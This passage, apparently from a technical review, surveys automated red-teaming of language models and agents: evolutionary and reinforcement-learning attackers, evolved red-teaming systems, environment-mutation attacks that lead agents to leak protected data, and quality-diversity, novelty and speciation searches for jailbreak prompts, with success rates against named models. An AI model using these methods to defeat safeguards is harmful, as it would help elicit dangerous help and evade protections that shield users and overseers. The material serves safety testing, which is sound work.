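The study used gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers, but its results are not a direct comparison of these methods, because the team chose for each defense the attack it expected to work best. It used evolutionary search against eight defenses, all in AgentDojo, and reinforcement learning against the other four, in different tests.

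RPO, which adds optimized text to the model's prompt to prevent harmful answers, was the only defense tested against two automated attack methods. The gradient attack, GCG, succeeded on 96% of harmful requests and reinforcement learning on 98%, a difference too small to rank them. The team still considers gradient attacks unreliable, because there are so many possible prompts and a small change in wording can shift a model's behavior unpredictably. They may well be right, but the study's only gradient attack succeeded, so their judgment rests on other experience.

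The human comparison is closer to a direct test. More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and the evolutionary search was also run on 29 of the contest's scenarios. Each of these scenarios had at least one successful human attacker, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, many people worked on each scenario, while the search was run only once on each, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. Skilled people therefore still found attacks that the search missed, but the best of these three did only slightly better than a single run of the search.

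*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) compared evolutionary search with reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same small attack-writing model (Qwen2-1.5B), the same critic and 260 queries. They performed similarly against small open models, but against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, evolutionary search succeeded 13.9% of the time and reinforcement learning 36.57%.

This suggests that learning from the scores can beat keeping and rewriting good attacks when the target is harder. But the matched conditions also weakened the evolutionary search. Nasr's team had used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the mutator and about three times as many queries. A small model probably handicaps evolution more than reinforcement learning, because evolution relies on what the mutator already knows, while reinforcement learning can train a weak attacker to improve.

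*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring attacks by the total computation they use, because a query from one method can require far more computation than a query from another. *Claudini* used a fixed computing budget for this reason, but only to compare gradient-style attacks. Dong and colleagues conclude that studies of evolutionary attacks often change the mutations, the scoring and the budget at once, which makes it hard to tell how much evolution itself contributes.

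### Evolving whole red-teaming systems

An evolutionary search can evolve whole red-teaming systems as well as prompts. A red-teaming system is a program that determines how to write attacks, when to query the target and how to use the responses. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) evolved such programs, using GPT-5 to design them.

The search began with two systems designed by people. In each of ten generations, GPT-5 read the archive of earlier systems and their scores and wrote three new ones. Each new system was tested on 16 harmful requests, and the best of the three was then tested on 50 and added to the archive. Fitness was the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the system found a prompt that the judge accepted.

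The best evolved systems reached success rates of 96% on Llama-2-7B, 98% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on Qwen3-8B. The strongest earlier method in the comparison reached 60% on Llama-2-7B. Human raters agreed with 91% of the successes they checked, so judge errors explain only a small part of the result. With a new search against each model but no further evolution, the systems also reached 100% on GPT-5.1, 88% on GPT-5.2, 60% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system evolved on Llama-2-7B used about 94 queries per success on GPT-5.1 and 957 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

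Most of the search's power seems to have come from the designer's knowledge and a good starting point, rather than from selection. When GPT-5 wrote only one system per generation, leaving nothing to choose between, the best score was just 6% lower. Two other changes hurt the results more. Without the stronger of the two starting systems, the search stopped improving after the second generation. With DeepSeek-R1 as the designer, it barely improved on the systems it started with.

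Yuan and colleagues also found signs of mode collapse. In the run against Llama-2-7B, all ten generations used attack templates, and eight used the same technique for suppressing refusals. All ten also contained their own mutation and crossover steps, so the search for red-teaming systems kept producing genetic algorithms. The team attributes the repetition to GPT-5's exposure to existing red-teaming research, which it kept drawing on.

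This differs from the narrowing in Tava's experiments, where a slightly more successful style of attack gradually took over. Here, the mutator produced similar designs from the start, so selection had few distinct designs to choose from. In a separate version of the search, the team rewarded prompts for being unlike earlier successes, and the attacks became more spread out over the generations. But a prompt had to succeed to earn this reward, as with the diversity rewards for trained attackers.

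Mistakes about which techniques work can also cause narrowing. *RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolves a written guide that helps an attacking agent choose among seven tools. If the agent often uses a favorite tool early in an attack, that tool will appear in many records of successful attacks, even when a later tool caused the success. The guide then recommends the favorite, the agent uses it more, and the bias grows. To prevent this, the team credits only the last tool used before a success. It also keeps a new version of the guide only if it improves results on a separate set of cases.

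### Evolving the agent's environment

A tester can keep the request to an agent fixed and evolve the situation in which the agent works. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 10,513 scenarios for this purpose in *OpenART Arena*. Each has an ordinary task, a simulated environment and a hidden safety rule. In one, the agent must publish a weekly report on changes to a cloud platform without exposing protected records. The median scenario takes 97 tool calls.

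In each round, an attacking model changes parts of the environment, such as files, tools or the agent's memory. The agent then attempts the same task, and a program checks whether it broke the safety rule. The search keeps the most effective combinations of changes and varies them for later rounds. The task and the rule stay fixed, so the attacker cannot succeed simply by asking for something harmful.

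The team tested 15 agent programs with five models each, for a total of 75 combinations. An attack counted as successful only if both the checking program and a separate language model classified it as a success. The overall success rate was 85.0%, ranging from 59.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 94.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rate also depended on the agent program. With Claude Opus 4.8, it was 38.2% in the coding agent Aider and 65.4% in Copilot CLI, although Aider also completed fewer of its ordinary tasks.

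To see what made the search effective, the team removed parts of it and attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro again with the same budget. The full search succeeded 94.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% when it could change only the files in the agent's workspace and 81.6% when it could change only the agent's instructions. Removing the archive of successful attacks lowered the success rate by 3.9 percentage points. Changing the environment therefore helped more than keeping the archive, much as the designer model mattered more than selection in AgenticRed.

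The environment mattered more in longer tasks. In tests with GPT-5.5, the full search beat the instruction-only version by about 2 percentage points in the simplest scenarios and 17 in those with the most tool calls and the longest chains of dependent steps. Across 10,000 runs, the agent took a median of 37 actions between first reading something the attacker had changed and first producing an unsafe output, so a test that stopped after a few steps would have missed most of these failures.

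Of the searches described here, OpenART is the closest to what would have been needed to find Anthropic's incidents, because what was rare in those incidents was the situation, not the wording of a prompt. But an attacker built OpenART's situations, so the failures are triggered, and at 85% they are far from rare. The search can also detect only failures that its hidden rule already covers. OpenART checks for leaks of protected information, so an agent that broke into an outside company's server without leaking any could pass, and the search would have no basis for keeping the environment that caused the break-in.

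## Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search keeps the best example of each kind of solution, instead of the best solutions overall. Each candidate competes only with others of its own kind, whereas in an ordinary evolutionary search all candidates compete with each other, and a new kind of solution disappears unless it does well almost immediately. In red-teaming, this produces a collection of varied attacks, such as the most effective prompt found for each combination of topic and style.

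Most of this work builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Novelty search, one of its forerunners, rewards candidates only for being different.

### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune explain the algorithm with robot design. Suppose an engineer wants fast robots and also wants to know how speed depends on height and weight. Speed is the fitness, and height and weight are the descriptors. The engineer divides each descriptor into ranges, which gives a grid with one cell for each combination, such as tall and light. Each cell has room for one robot, the fastest of that build found so far, which is called the elite. The search then runs as follows:

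1. Generate some random candidates, measure the fitness and descriptors of each, and put each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the fittest.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its elite.
3. Mutate the copy.
4. Measure the new candidate's fitness and descriptors. The descriptors determine its cell, which may be far from its parent's.
5. If that cell is empty, or its elite has a lower fitness, store the new candidate there. Otherwise, discard it.
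6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 2 selects parents without regard to fitness, so the worst elite in the grid is as likely to become a parent as the best. In step 5, a new candidate can replace only the elite in its own cell. This limits mode collapse because, in a grid with ten styles, a slightly more successful style of attack can never hold more than a tenth of the cells.

### A small grid worked by hand

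Take a grid with two topics (fraud and hacking) and three styles (plain request, role play and misspelling). A judge scores each response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The search starts with two prompts: a plain request about fraud that scores 0.4 and a plain request about hacking that scores 0.3. The next four steps might go like this, with invented scores:

| Step | Parent | Cell of the new prompt | Score | Result |
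|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud, plain request (0.4) | Fraud, role play | 0.1 | Stored, because the cell is empty |
| 2 | Hacking, plain request (0.3) | Hacking, plain request | 0.2 | Discarded, because the elite scores 0.3 |
| 3 | Fraud, role play (0.1) | Hacking, role play | 0.8 | Stored, because the cell is empty |
| 4 | Hacking, role play (0.8) | Fraud, role play | 0.7 | Replaces the elite that scored 0.1 |

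The role-play prompt from step 1 was the weakest of the three in the grid. A search that kept only the top two would have deleted it, but its descendant in step 3 became the strongest prompt of all. Researchers call such a prompt a stepping stone.

Mouret and Clune found the same pattern when they used MAP-Elites to design small neural networks. Most elites had a parent in a nearby region of the grid, but the four lineages the researchers traced back to the start crossed large parts of it, and all began with the same network. MAP-Elites also found better networks than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance.

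MAP-Elites didn't do better on every measure. In a second experiment, with simulated soft robots, its best robot was not significantly faster than the best robots from two ordinary evolutionary searches. Counting only the cells each method had filled, its robots also fell further short of the best known robot for each cell, probably because MAP-Elites had spread the same number of tests over far more cells. Mouret and Clune published these results as preliminary.

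### What the choice of descriptors decides

Even when every candidate scores zero, as at the start of most searches for rare failures, MAP-Elites stores the first candidate to reach each empty cell, so its population spreads across the grid. Within a cell, however, the scores give it no basis for choosing between candidates until one scores above zero.

Spreading out helps only if the descriptors separate dangerous situations from harmless ones. Suppose a tester looking for the Anthropic incidents had used as descriptors whether an exercise had a live internet connection and whether it had a permitted solution. The grid would have had a cell for the dangerous combination, and the search would have kept an exercise that landed there. But a tester who had thought of both features could have written the exercise directly. Adding descriptors for everything that might matter isn't practical, since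 ten descriptors with ten values each make ten billion cells. Mouret and Clune list the fixed grid as a drawback, because the search cannot add kinds of cells that its designers left out.

A grid can still reveal something nobody was looking for. In the soft-robot experiment, the descriptors were the share of the available space that the robot filled and the share that was bone. One narrow column of the grid, at about 7% filled, contained surprisingly fast robots. They were all flat sheets, one unit thick, that moved well because of a quirk in the simulator. Thickness wasn't a descriptor, but the thin robots happened to fill little of the space. Mouret and Clune estimate that ordinary searches might have needed hundreds or thousands of runs to reveal this.

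### Coverage and QD-score

Researchers usually describe a finished archive with two numbers. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, define them as follows, where B is the set of all cells, R is the set of elites and f(x) is the fitness of elite x:

Coverage = |R| / |B|

QD-score = Σ f(x), summed over all x in R

At the end of the worked example, four of the six cells hold a prompt, so archive coverage is 67%. The QD-score is 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 2.2, out of a possible 6.

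Coverage counts a prompt that the target refused the same as one that worked, so it does not measure how many failures the search found or how many remain. The QD-score includes fitness, but ten prompts that score 0.1 add as much to it as one that scores 1. Both numbers also depend on how finely the tester divides the grid. Mouret and Clune calculate coverage from only the cells that can be filled, since some combinations cannot exist.

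### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use quality-diversity search to red-team language models. Its grid had 100 cells, which combined ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that Meta, where most of the team worked, later used the method to test and improve its Llama 3 models.

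The team's modified version of MAP-Elites picks the destination cell before the mutation, favoring cells whose prompts score poorly, and then asks a language model to rewrite the parent prompt to fit that cell. If the new prompt is too similar to its parent, the search discards it. Otherwise, the target responds to it, and a judge decides whether this response is more unsafe than the response to the cell's current elite. The team preferred comparisons to scores because no new prompt can beat one that has reached the top of a fixed scale.

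After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B that GPT-4 classified as unsafe. The rate was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates describe the prompts that survived the search rather than ordinary use.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared the method with two reduced versions of itself. One ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other mutated prompts only within their own cells. The full method beat both, which supports the idea of stepping stones. In a separate test, the team searched for trivia questions that the target would answer wrongly. The full method filled 97% of the grid with an average fitness of 0.91, and the version that started from scratch filled 90% with an average of 0.79. The archive therefore improved both coverage and fitness, but a good prompt writer achieved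 most of each without it.

The outside comparison was with PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly refines an attack on one request. Both methods searched for prompts that would elicit 100 specific harmful behaviors, and both used the same model to write the prompts. Rainbow Teaming produced 1,000 prompts and PAIR produced 2,000. By one judge's count, Rainbow Teaming elicited 41 of the behaviors and PAIR 11; by another's, 7 and 1. Rainbow Teaming elicited more by both counts, but its result differed almost sixfold between judges. The prompt counts leave out the candidates that Rainbow Teaming discarded, so they don't establish that the budgets were equal. None of the baselines was gradient-based.

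A full grid can also contain less variety than it appears to. The risk categories and styles overlap, so one effective prompt can fit several cells with small changes. When the team removed the rule against prompts that resemble their parents, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but a standard measure of overlap in the prompts' wording also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had begun to reuse the same strong prompts across the grid, a problem known as mode collapse.

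The team also fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 prompts from the archives, then tested it on 300 others from the same kind of search. The success rate of those 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when the team ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the final archive succeeded. Testing only the 300 saved prompts would have missed nearly all of these failures.

### Keeping many prompts in each cell

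A search that keeps only one prompt per cell discards many attacks that work. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts. It scores each prompt by the probability that a judge model assigns to the response being unsafe, and stores every prompt that scores above a threshold, usually 0.6.

Against Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus collected about 10,400 prompts, compared with Rainbow Teaming's 100. To make the success rates comparable, the team also took only the best prompt from each RainbowPlus cell. On one set of starting prompts, 96% of these succeeded, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming. On Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 90% and 6%. Both methods ran for 1,000 iterations, but RainbowPlus had a much larger budget because it generated 20 candidates per iteration, while Rainbow Teaming generated one. The additional prompts added little variety in wording, since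 the two methods had almost the same diversity score on most targets.

Such success rates can change easily. In one of the team's own tests, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 raised the attack success rate against the same target from 66% to 94%, only because the stricter rule kept more of the weak prompts out of the archive.

Dang and colleagues also compared RainbowPlus with nine other methods on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. They counted an attack as successful if any rewritten version of the request succeeded. GCG, the one gradient-based method among the nine, succeeded on an average of 59.7% of requests across ten open models. RainbowPlus averaged 93.8% on the same ten models. The paper instead compares GCG's average with 81.1% for RainbowPlus, but that figure includes two commercial models for which there is no GCG result.

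This is a large difference, but the comparison doesn't control for the resources each attack used, because the team took the GCG results from earlier papers instead of running the attack themselves. RainbowPlus was much less successful against the two commercial models. It succeeded on 29% of requests to GPT-4o Mini and 6% of requests to GPT-4.1 Nano, where an attack called AutoDAN-Turbo reached 20.5%.

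### Training attackers to fill the grid

Wang and colleagues combined a quality-diversity archive with attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Their method, QDRT, trains four small attackers and gives each a different set of attack styles. The grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. In each training step, an attacker gets a category c and a style s and writes a prompt x. Its reward is an average over the target's possible responses y:

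reward = average of [ p(c | x, y) × p(s | x) × toxicity(x, y) ]

Here, p(c | x, y) is the probability that the response belongs to the requested category, and p(s | x) is the probability that the prompt has the requested style. Judge models estimate all three factors. If a response has a toxicity of 0.9 and a 0.9 probability of matching the category, but the prompt has only a 0.1 probability of matching the style, the reward is about 0.08. An attacker therefore gets little reward for repeating one successful style. The archive keeps the most toxic attacks for each cell, and the attackers also learn from these.

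The table gives the QD-score for each method, with coverage in brackets. Ruby Teaming is a version of Rainbow Teaming with a memory of earlier attacks. REINFORCE and GFlowNets each train a single attacker, and GFlowNets encourages variety in the attacker's prompts.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 (58%) | 74.8 (82%) | 64.6 (54%) |
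| REINFORCE | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNets | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| QDRT | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

QDRT's advantage over GFlowNets is almost entirely that it found failures in more categories and styles. The failures were about as toxic on average. Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average toxicity per filled cell of 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets on Llama. GFlowNets is slightly ahead on Gemma, and QDRT is slightly ahead on Qwen.

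Wang and colleagues report that all methods had the same number of evaluations and training steps, which makes this the best-matched comparison of the three. It still favored QDRT in two ways. First, QDRT's reward used the same cells that the final measures count, while the other trained attackers had no information about those cells. Second, Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming started from weaker prompts than the trained attackers did. On Llama, an attacker fine-tuned on the better prompts reached 60% coverage before any reinforcement learning, more than Rainbow Teaming reached by the end.

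The style labels could also have been a weakness, since a model assigned them. When the team had a different model relabel the prompts, QDRT's scores fell by 2% to 10% but were still the highest. REINFORCE, GFlowNets and QDRT all use gradients to train attackers, but the study did not include an attack like GCG, which uses the target's own gradients.

### Evolving strategies instead of wording

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolved descriptions of attacks instead of their text. Each description names a strategy, such as a hypothetical scenario, and an encoding, such as ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. A program turns the description into a prompt. The descriptors were strategy, encoding and prompt length, each divided into six categories, which makes 216 cells. The search had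 a population of 30 and ran for up to 30 generations.

The search filled 36 cells, or 17%. Some of the others may be impossible to fill, because the strategy and encoding largely determine how long a prompt is. The best attacks scored 0.8 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (compliance). GPT-4o-mini was vulnerable to hypothetical scenarios in ROT13 but refused direct requests, while direct requests in ROT13 worked on Gemini.

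Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave ambiguous answers to every strategy, and no attack on it scored above 0.4. Mitra concludes that these answers gave the search no gradient to follow. The archive still held many kinds of attack, but none was a better starting point than the others.

These results are weak evidence about dangerous behavior. The judge looked for refusal phrases and misclassified about 12% of the 50 responses Mitra checked. Every prompt also used the same placeholder request, to explain "how to do something harmful", so a high score shows that the model didn't refuse, but not that it gave dangerous help. Mitra argues that gradient-based attacks produce unreadable text but didn't test one, or any other baseline, so the study can't show what the archive added.

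None of these four studies compares quality-diversity search with a gradient attack on the target model at equal compute. The targets were also mostly small open models that failed often. The results therefore show that an archive helps collect varied failures, but leave open whether it helps find rare ones.

### Searching for situations

Outside language models, Fontaine and Nikolaidis used quality-diversity search to look for dangerous situations in human-robot interaction (*Evaluating Human–Robot Interaction Algorithms in Shared Autonomy via Quality Diversity Scenario Generation*, 2022). In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control a movement together, so a failure can depend on the person's actions as well as the robot's. Samvelyan and colleagues include this among several studies that search for environments where automated or partly automated systems perform badly, and they consider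 this work closely related to Rainbow Teaming.

Samvelyan's thesis applies the idea to TiZero, an AI system that plays a football video game. A method called MADRID divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. It compared TiZero with several reference players, which are other AI systems that can play from the same position. For each cell and reference player, it kept the starting situation with the highest regret, meaning the one where the reference player outperformed TiZero by the most. In some of the situations it found, TiZero handled the offside rule badly.

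If the fitness measured only how badly the target did, the search would fill up with positions from which nobody could score. Regret solves this problem, which also affects tests of AI agents, because it is zero when the reference player fails as well. The descriptors are also more reliable than attack styles, since a program can read the ball's position exactly, whereas a model can misclassify a prompt as role play.

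### Lucky members

Because a model's responses vary, one test of a prompt is a noisy measure of its fitness. Suppose a search tries 500 prompts once each, and every prompt has a 1% chance of eliciting a harmful response. About five will produce one and look better than the rest, even though all 500 are equally effective. If the tester tries those five again, there is a 95% chance that none of them will produce a harmful response.

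MAP-Elites makes this worse because it stores each cell's highest score so far. A lucky prompt keeps its score, and a better prompt that fails on its only try cannot replace it. Rainbow Teaming's 2,000 iterations averaged 20 candidates for each of its 100 cells. If every candidate had a 1% elicitation probability, about 18 cells would have at least one success. The archive would appear to show 18 combinations of topic and style that break the model, even though candidates in all 100 cells were equally likely to succeed.

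The simplest remedy is to test each candidate several times and use its average score, but testing 500 prompts 100 times each takes 50,000 queries. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) notes that MAP-Elites already needs many evaluations.

Retesting only the candidates that look good takes fewer queries. In the example, the first round uses 500 queries, and testing the five apparent successes 100 times each uses 500 more. A prompt that works half the time would succeed about 50 times in the retest, while a prompt that passed the first round by luck would succeed about once. The archive can then lower the second prompt's score, which lets a better one take its cell. However, a prompt that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing the first round, so the search will lose some good candidates.

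Another remedy is to keep several members in each cell, so that one lucky score doesn't exclude everything else. Dang and colleagues list robustness to noise among the benefits. But RainbowPlus never retests or removes stored prompts, so prompts that scored well by luck accumulate along with the good ones. Keeping several members helps most when the search also retests them.

Rainbow Teaming's judge compares each pair of responses several times, swaps their order and takes a majority vote. This reduces the judge's errors, but it doesn't measure how often a prompt produces a harmful response, because the search saves the elite's original response and uses it in every later comparison. If that response was a one-in-a-hundred accident, more judging will only confirm that it was harmful. Repeated judging also can't remove mistakes that a judge makes consistently. When Samvelyan and colleagues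 searched for prompts that would get help with cyberattacks, the automatic judge counted every prompt in the archive as a success, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%.

A tester should therefore check separately whether the saved response is really harmful and how often the prompt produces such a response. A harmful response is a real failure of the model, even if the prompt never produces another one. If the response is harmless, the hit was a mistake and the tester can delete it.

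For rare catastrophic behavior, this second kind of lucky hit may be the most important thing the search finds. An elicitation probability of 1% is low for an attack but very high for a behavior that must never happen. If users send 10,000 prompts of that kind, about 100 will get a harmful response. An attacker who can retry has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and 95% within 300. Even if a retest of 100 samples produces no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

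In some of their tests, Samvelyan and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. A prompt that produces a harmful response 30% of the time then has a 76% chance of counting as a success. This reasonably describes the risk from a persistent user who keeps retrying, but the result is not comparable with a success rate based on single responses.

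Averaging helps a search decide which prompts to mutate, but it can erase the evidence of a rare failure. Replacing a prompt that triggers harmful responses 1% of the time with one that triggers them 60% of the time improves the archive, but may lose the only sign of a much worse behavior. A tester can avoid this by saving every harmful response in a separate log, even if the search discards the prompt that produced it. The tester can also use the log to estimate the failure rate across all 500 prompts in the example. Five failures in 500 tries suggest a rate of about 1%, which matters more than which five prompts happened to reveal it.

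## Novelty search and speciation

MAP-Elites protects unusual attacks by giving each kind its own cell, but the tester has to choose the descriptors before the search begins. Two older methods, novelty search and speciation, don't need descriptors. Novelty search ignores the goal and selects candidates only for being unlike earlier ones. Speciation still selects for the goal, but it sorts candidates into groups as they appear and has them compete mainly within their group. Both methods rely on a distance, a number for how different two candidates are, and their results depend heavily on which differences it measures.

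### How novelty search works

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) proposed novelty search for deceptive problems, in which a rising score leads the search the wrong way. Its example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first push your fingers together, but a score based on how far apart they are would count that as a step backward.

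In novelty search, the tester decides how to record a candidate's behavior, for example as the spot where a robot stops. The candidate's novelty is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbors:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here, μ₁ to μₖ are the k candidates whose behavior is closest to that of x, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries. The candidates with the highest novelty become parents, and any candidate whose novelty is above a fixed threshold enters the archive. If k is 3 and a robot stops 1, 2 and 3 meters from where its nearest neighbors stopped, its novelty is 2. A robot that stops 20, 25 and 30 meters from where its nearest neighbors stopped has a novelty of 25, so it ranks higher even if it ended up farther from the goal. The search checks each candidate against the goal only to know when to stop.

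### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots that had to get through a maze in a fixed time. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. They compared choosing parents by novelty (judged by where the robot stopped), by fitness (how close to the goal it stopped) and at random. They ran each search 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

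| Parents chosen by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Even in the medium maze, the fitness search needed about three times as many evaluations as novelty search (56,334 versus 18,274). In the hard maze, it did no better than chance. That maze has dead ends that are close to the goal but walled off from it, and a robot stuck in one scores well. A robot that takes the real route must first move away from the goal, so it scores worse and selection discards it. In novelty search, robots that end up in a dead end no longer score well once a few others have stopped there, and the next robot to reach somewhere new becomes a parent.

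### From the maze to rare failures

The last row of the table is the most relevant to failures that a judge can only mark yes or no, because selection is then random until the search finds its first failure. Novelty search solved the hard maze almost ten times as often as random selection, so a measure of novelty can guide a search that gets no direction from its judge.

The maze's walls, however, limited the number of places a robot could end up. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and fitness search solved it in only 2. A robot could now earn novelty by stopping at a new spot in the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze.

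Text is much more like the open field. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and most differences between them are unrelated to danger. A search that rewarded only new prompts or new responses could keep producing harmless ones indefinitely. An agent in a simulated workplace is closer to the walled maze, because it has a limited set of tools and files.

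### Curiosity-driven red-teaming

Red-teamers have mostly added novelty to a goal instead of replacing the goal with it. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, did this with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, because such attackers tend to narrow to a few successful prompts. Leaving out two terms that keep the prompts readable and the attacker's choices varied, the reward for a prompt x with response y is

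reward = R(y) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)

R(y) is a classifier's toxicity score for the response. B₁ is higher when the prompt shares fewer phrases with earlier prompts, and B₂ is higher when its meaning is further from theirs. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much novelty counts.

This attacker got more toxic responses from two small instruction-following models than an attacker trained on toxicity alone did, and its prompts were more varied. When the target only had to continue movie reviews, toxicity was about the same and variety was again higher. Making the attacker's word choices more random increased variety much less. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to memory, since only the novelty terms compare a prompt with those the attacker has already tried.

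The attacker also found 196 prompts that drew responses classified as toxic from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had produced none on a standard set of test prompts. The search may therefore have found failures that a fixed test misses, but some of the 196 are probably mistakes by the classifier. In one example, the attacker asks what a child can do for a parent, and the model replies that children cannot provide any support. The classifier gave this reply an 85% probability of being toxic. In another, the model denies that college football is a real activity. These replies are hardly hate speech, but they are strange answers to ordinary questions, and they resemble spontaneous failures more than most red-teaming results do.

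Hong and colleagues warn that the novelty weights need tuning to keep novelty from crowding out the goal. Beutel and colleagues also include a novelty term in their reward, and they found their results sensitive to how they shaped the reward.

*RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the method and two of its successors on common code. One successor, DiveR-CT, did better than the original. It measures novelty by nearest neighbors, as novelty search does, and limits gibberish instead of applying a penalty that higher toxicity can offset. The other, CALM, rewards novelty at every token and performed about as well as methods that reward whole prompts. None of the existing methods scored above 0.5 on a combined measure of toxicity and diversity. Both attacker and target were GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

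In 2026, He and colleagues pointed out that the similarity between whole prompts depends mostly on names, email addresses and account numbers, so the same trick can look new when the task changes. To check whether PIPETTE's bonus for new strategies avoids this, they measured how well the strategies found during training explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. PIPETTE reached about 0.60 with one model and 0.77 with another. RL-Hammer, a method that has used text-distance rewards, leveled off near 0.20 and 0.35. The comparison somewhat favors PIPETTE because its training reward used the same scale.

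### How speciation works

Speciation groups similar candidates into species, which gives a new kind of candidate time to improve. A species resembles a cell in a MAP-Elites grid, except that the search forms species from the distances between candidates, so unplanned species can emerge.

Speciation doesn't remove deception, because selection within each species still depends on a score. In the maze experiment, NEAT, the algorithm that evolved the robots' networks, sorted them into species by structure, yet the fitness search failed in 37 of 40 runs. Lehman and Stanley note that the protection speciation offers can fail when differences in structure don't match differences in behavior.

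### ToxSearch-S

In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, Shelar and Desell (2026) added species to ToxSearch, their evolutionary search for prompts that draw toxic responses, and called the result ToxSearch-S. Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the prompts and answered them, and Google's Perspective API scored each response on eight attributes, including toxicity.

The highest-scoring prompt in a species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance between them is below 0.25. Otherwise, it goes into a reserve pool, where it can later start a new species. Each species holds up to 25 prompts and drops its weakest prompt when full. A species that goes seven generations without improving stops supplying parents, which leaves more queries for the other species.

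The team ran ToxSearch five times with species and five times without, for 50 generations each. The peak toxicity was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, and the median of the ten most toxic responses was 0.66 compared with 0.45. At the 95th percentile, the two searches were almost equal (0.30 and 0.31). Species therefore seemed to help only with the most extreme responses, which are the ones that matter in a search for rare failures. But a peak from five runs can depend on a single lucky prompt, and the two searches may have tested different numbers of prompts even though they ran for the same number of generations.

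The advantage disappeared in the next study, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), which gave each method 1,000 evaluations and seven runs. ToxSearch-S, which keeps species, had the lowest median peak toxicity, below plain ToxSearch and RainbowPlus, but the differences in peak were not statistically significant. Its best score also rose more slowly than theirs, and that difference was significant. Shelar and Desell suggest that species need longer runs to mature.

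Whether species improved diversity depended on the measure. Among the 50 most toxic prompts from each run, RainbowPlus's were the most spread out in meaning, but ToxSearch-S's formed more separate clusters.

The same study divided the work among several processors. Four processors cut the median run time from 12.8 hours to 4.0, a speedup of about 3.2 times, and two gave a speedup of 1.8 times. Runs with four processors also ended with more species, but the peak toxicity of those runs was not reliably higher.

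### Changing the distance and the grouping rule

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) tested two ways of measuring the distance between prompts and two rules for grouping prompts into species. The first distance compared the prompts' embeddings. The second used a model that estimates whether one text implies another, and counted two prompts as close if each implied the other. Under the leader rule, a prompt had to be close to a species' best member. The chain rule let a prompt join if it was close to any well-connected member, so a species could include two very different prompts connected by a series of intermediate ones.

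Each version ran ten times for 2,000 evaluations, as did a search without species. Fitness was a score from OpenAI's moderation tool for content that helps with illegal acts.

| Distance | Grouping rule | Median number of species | Median score of the top 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Chain | 55 | 0.80 |
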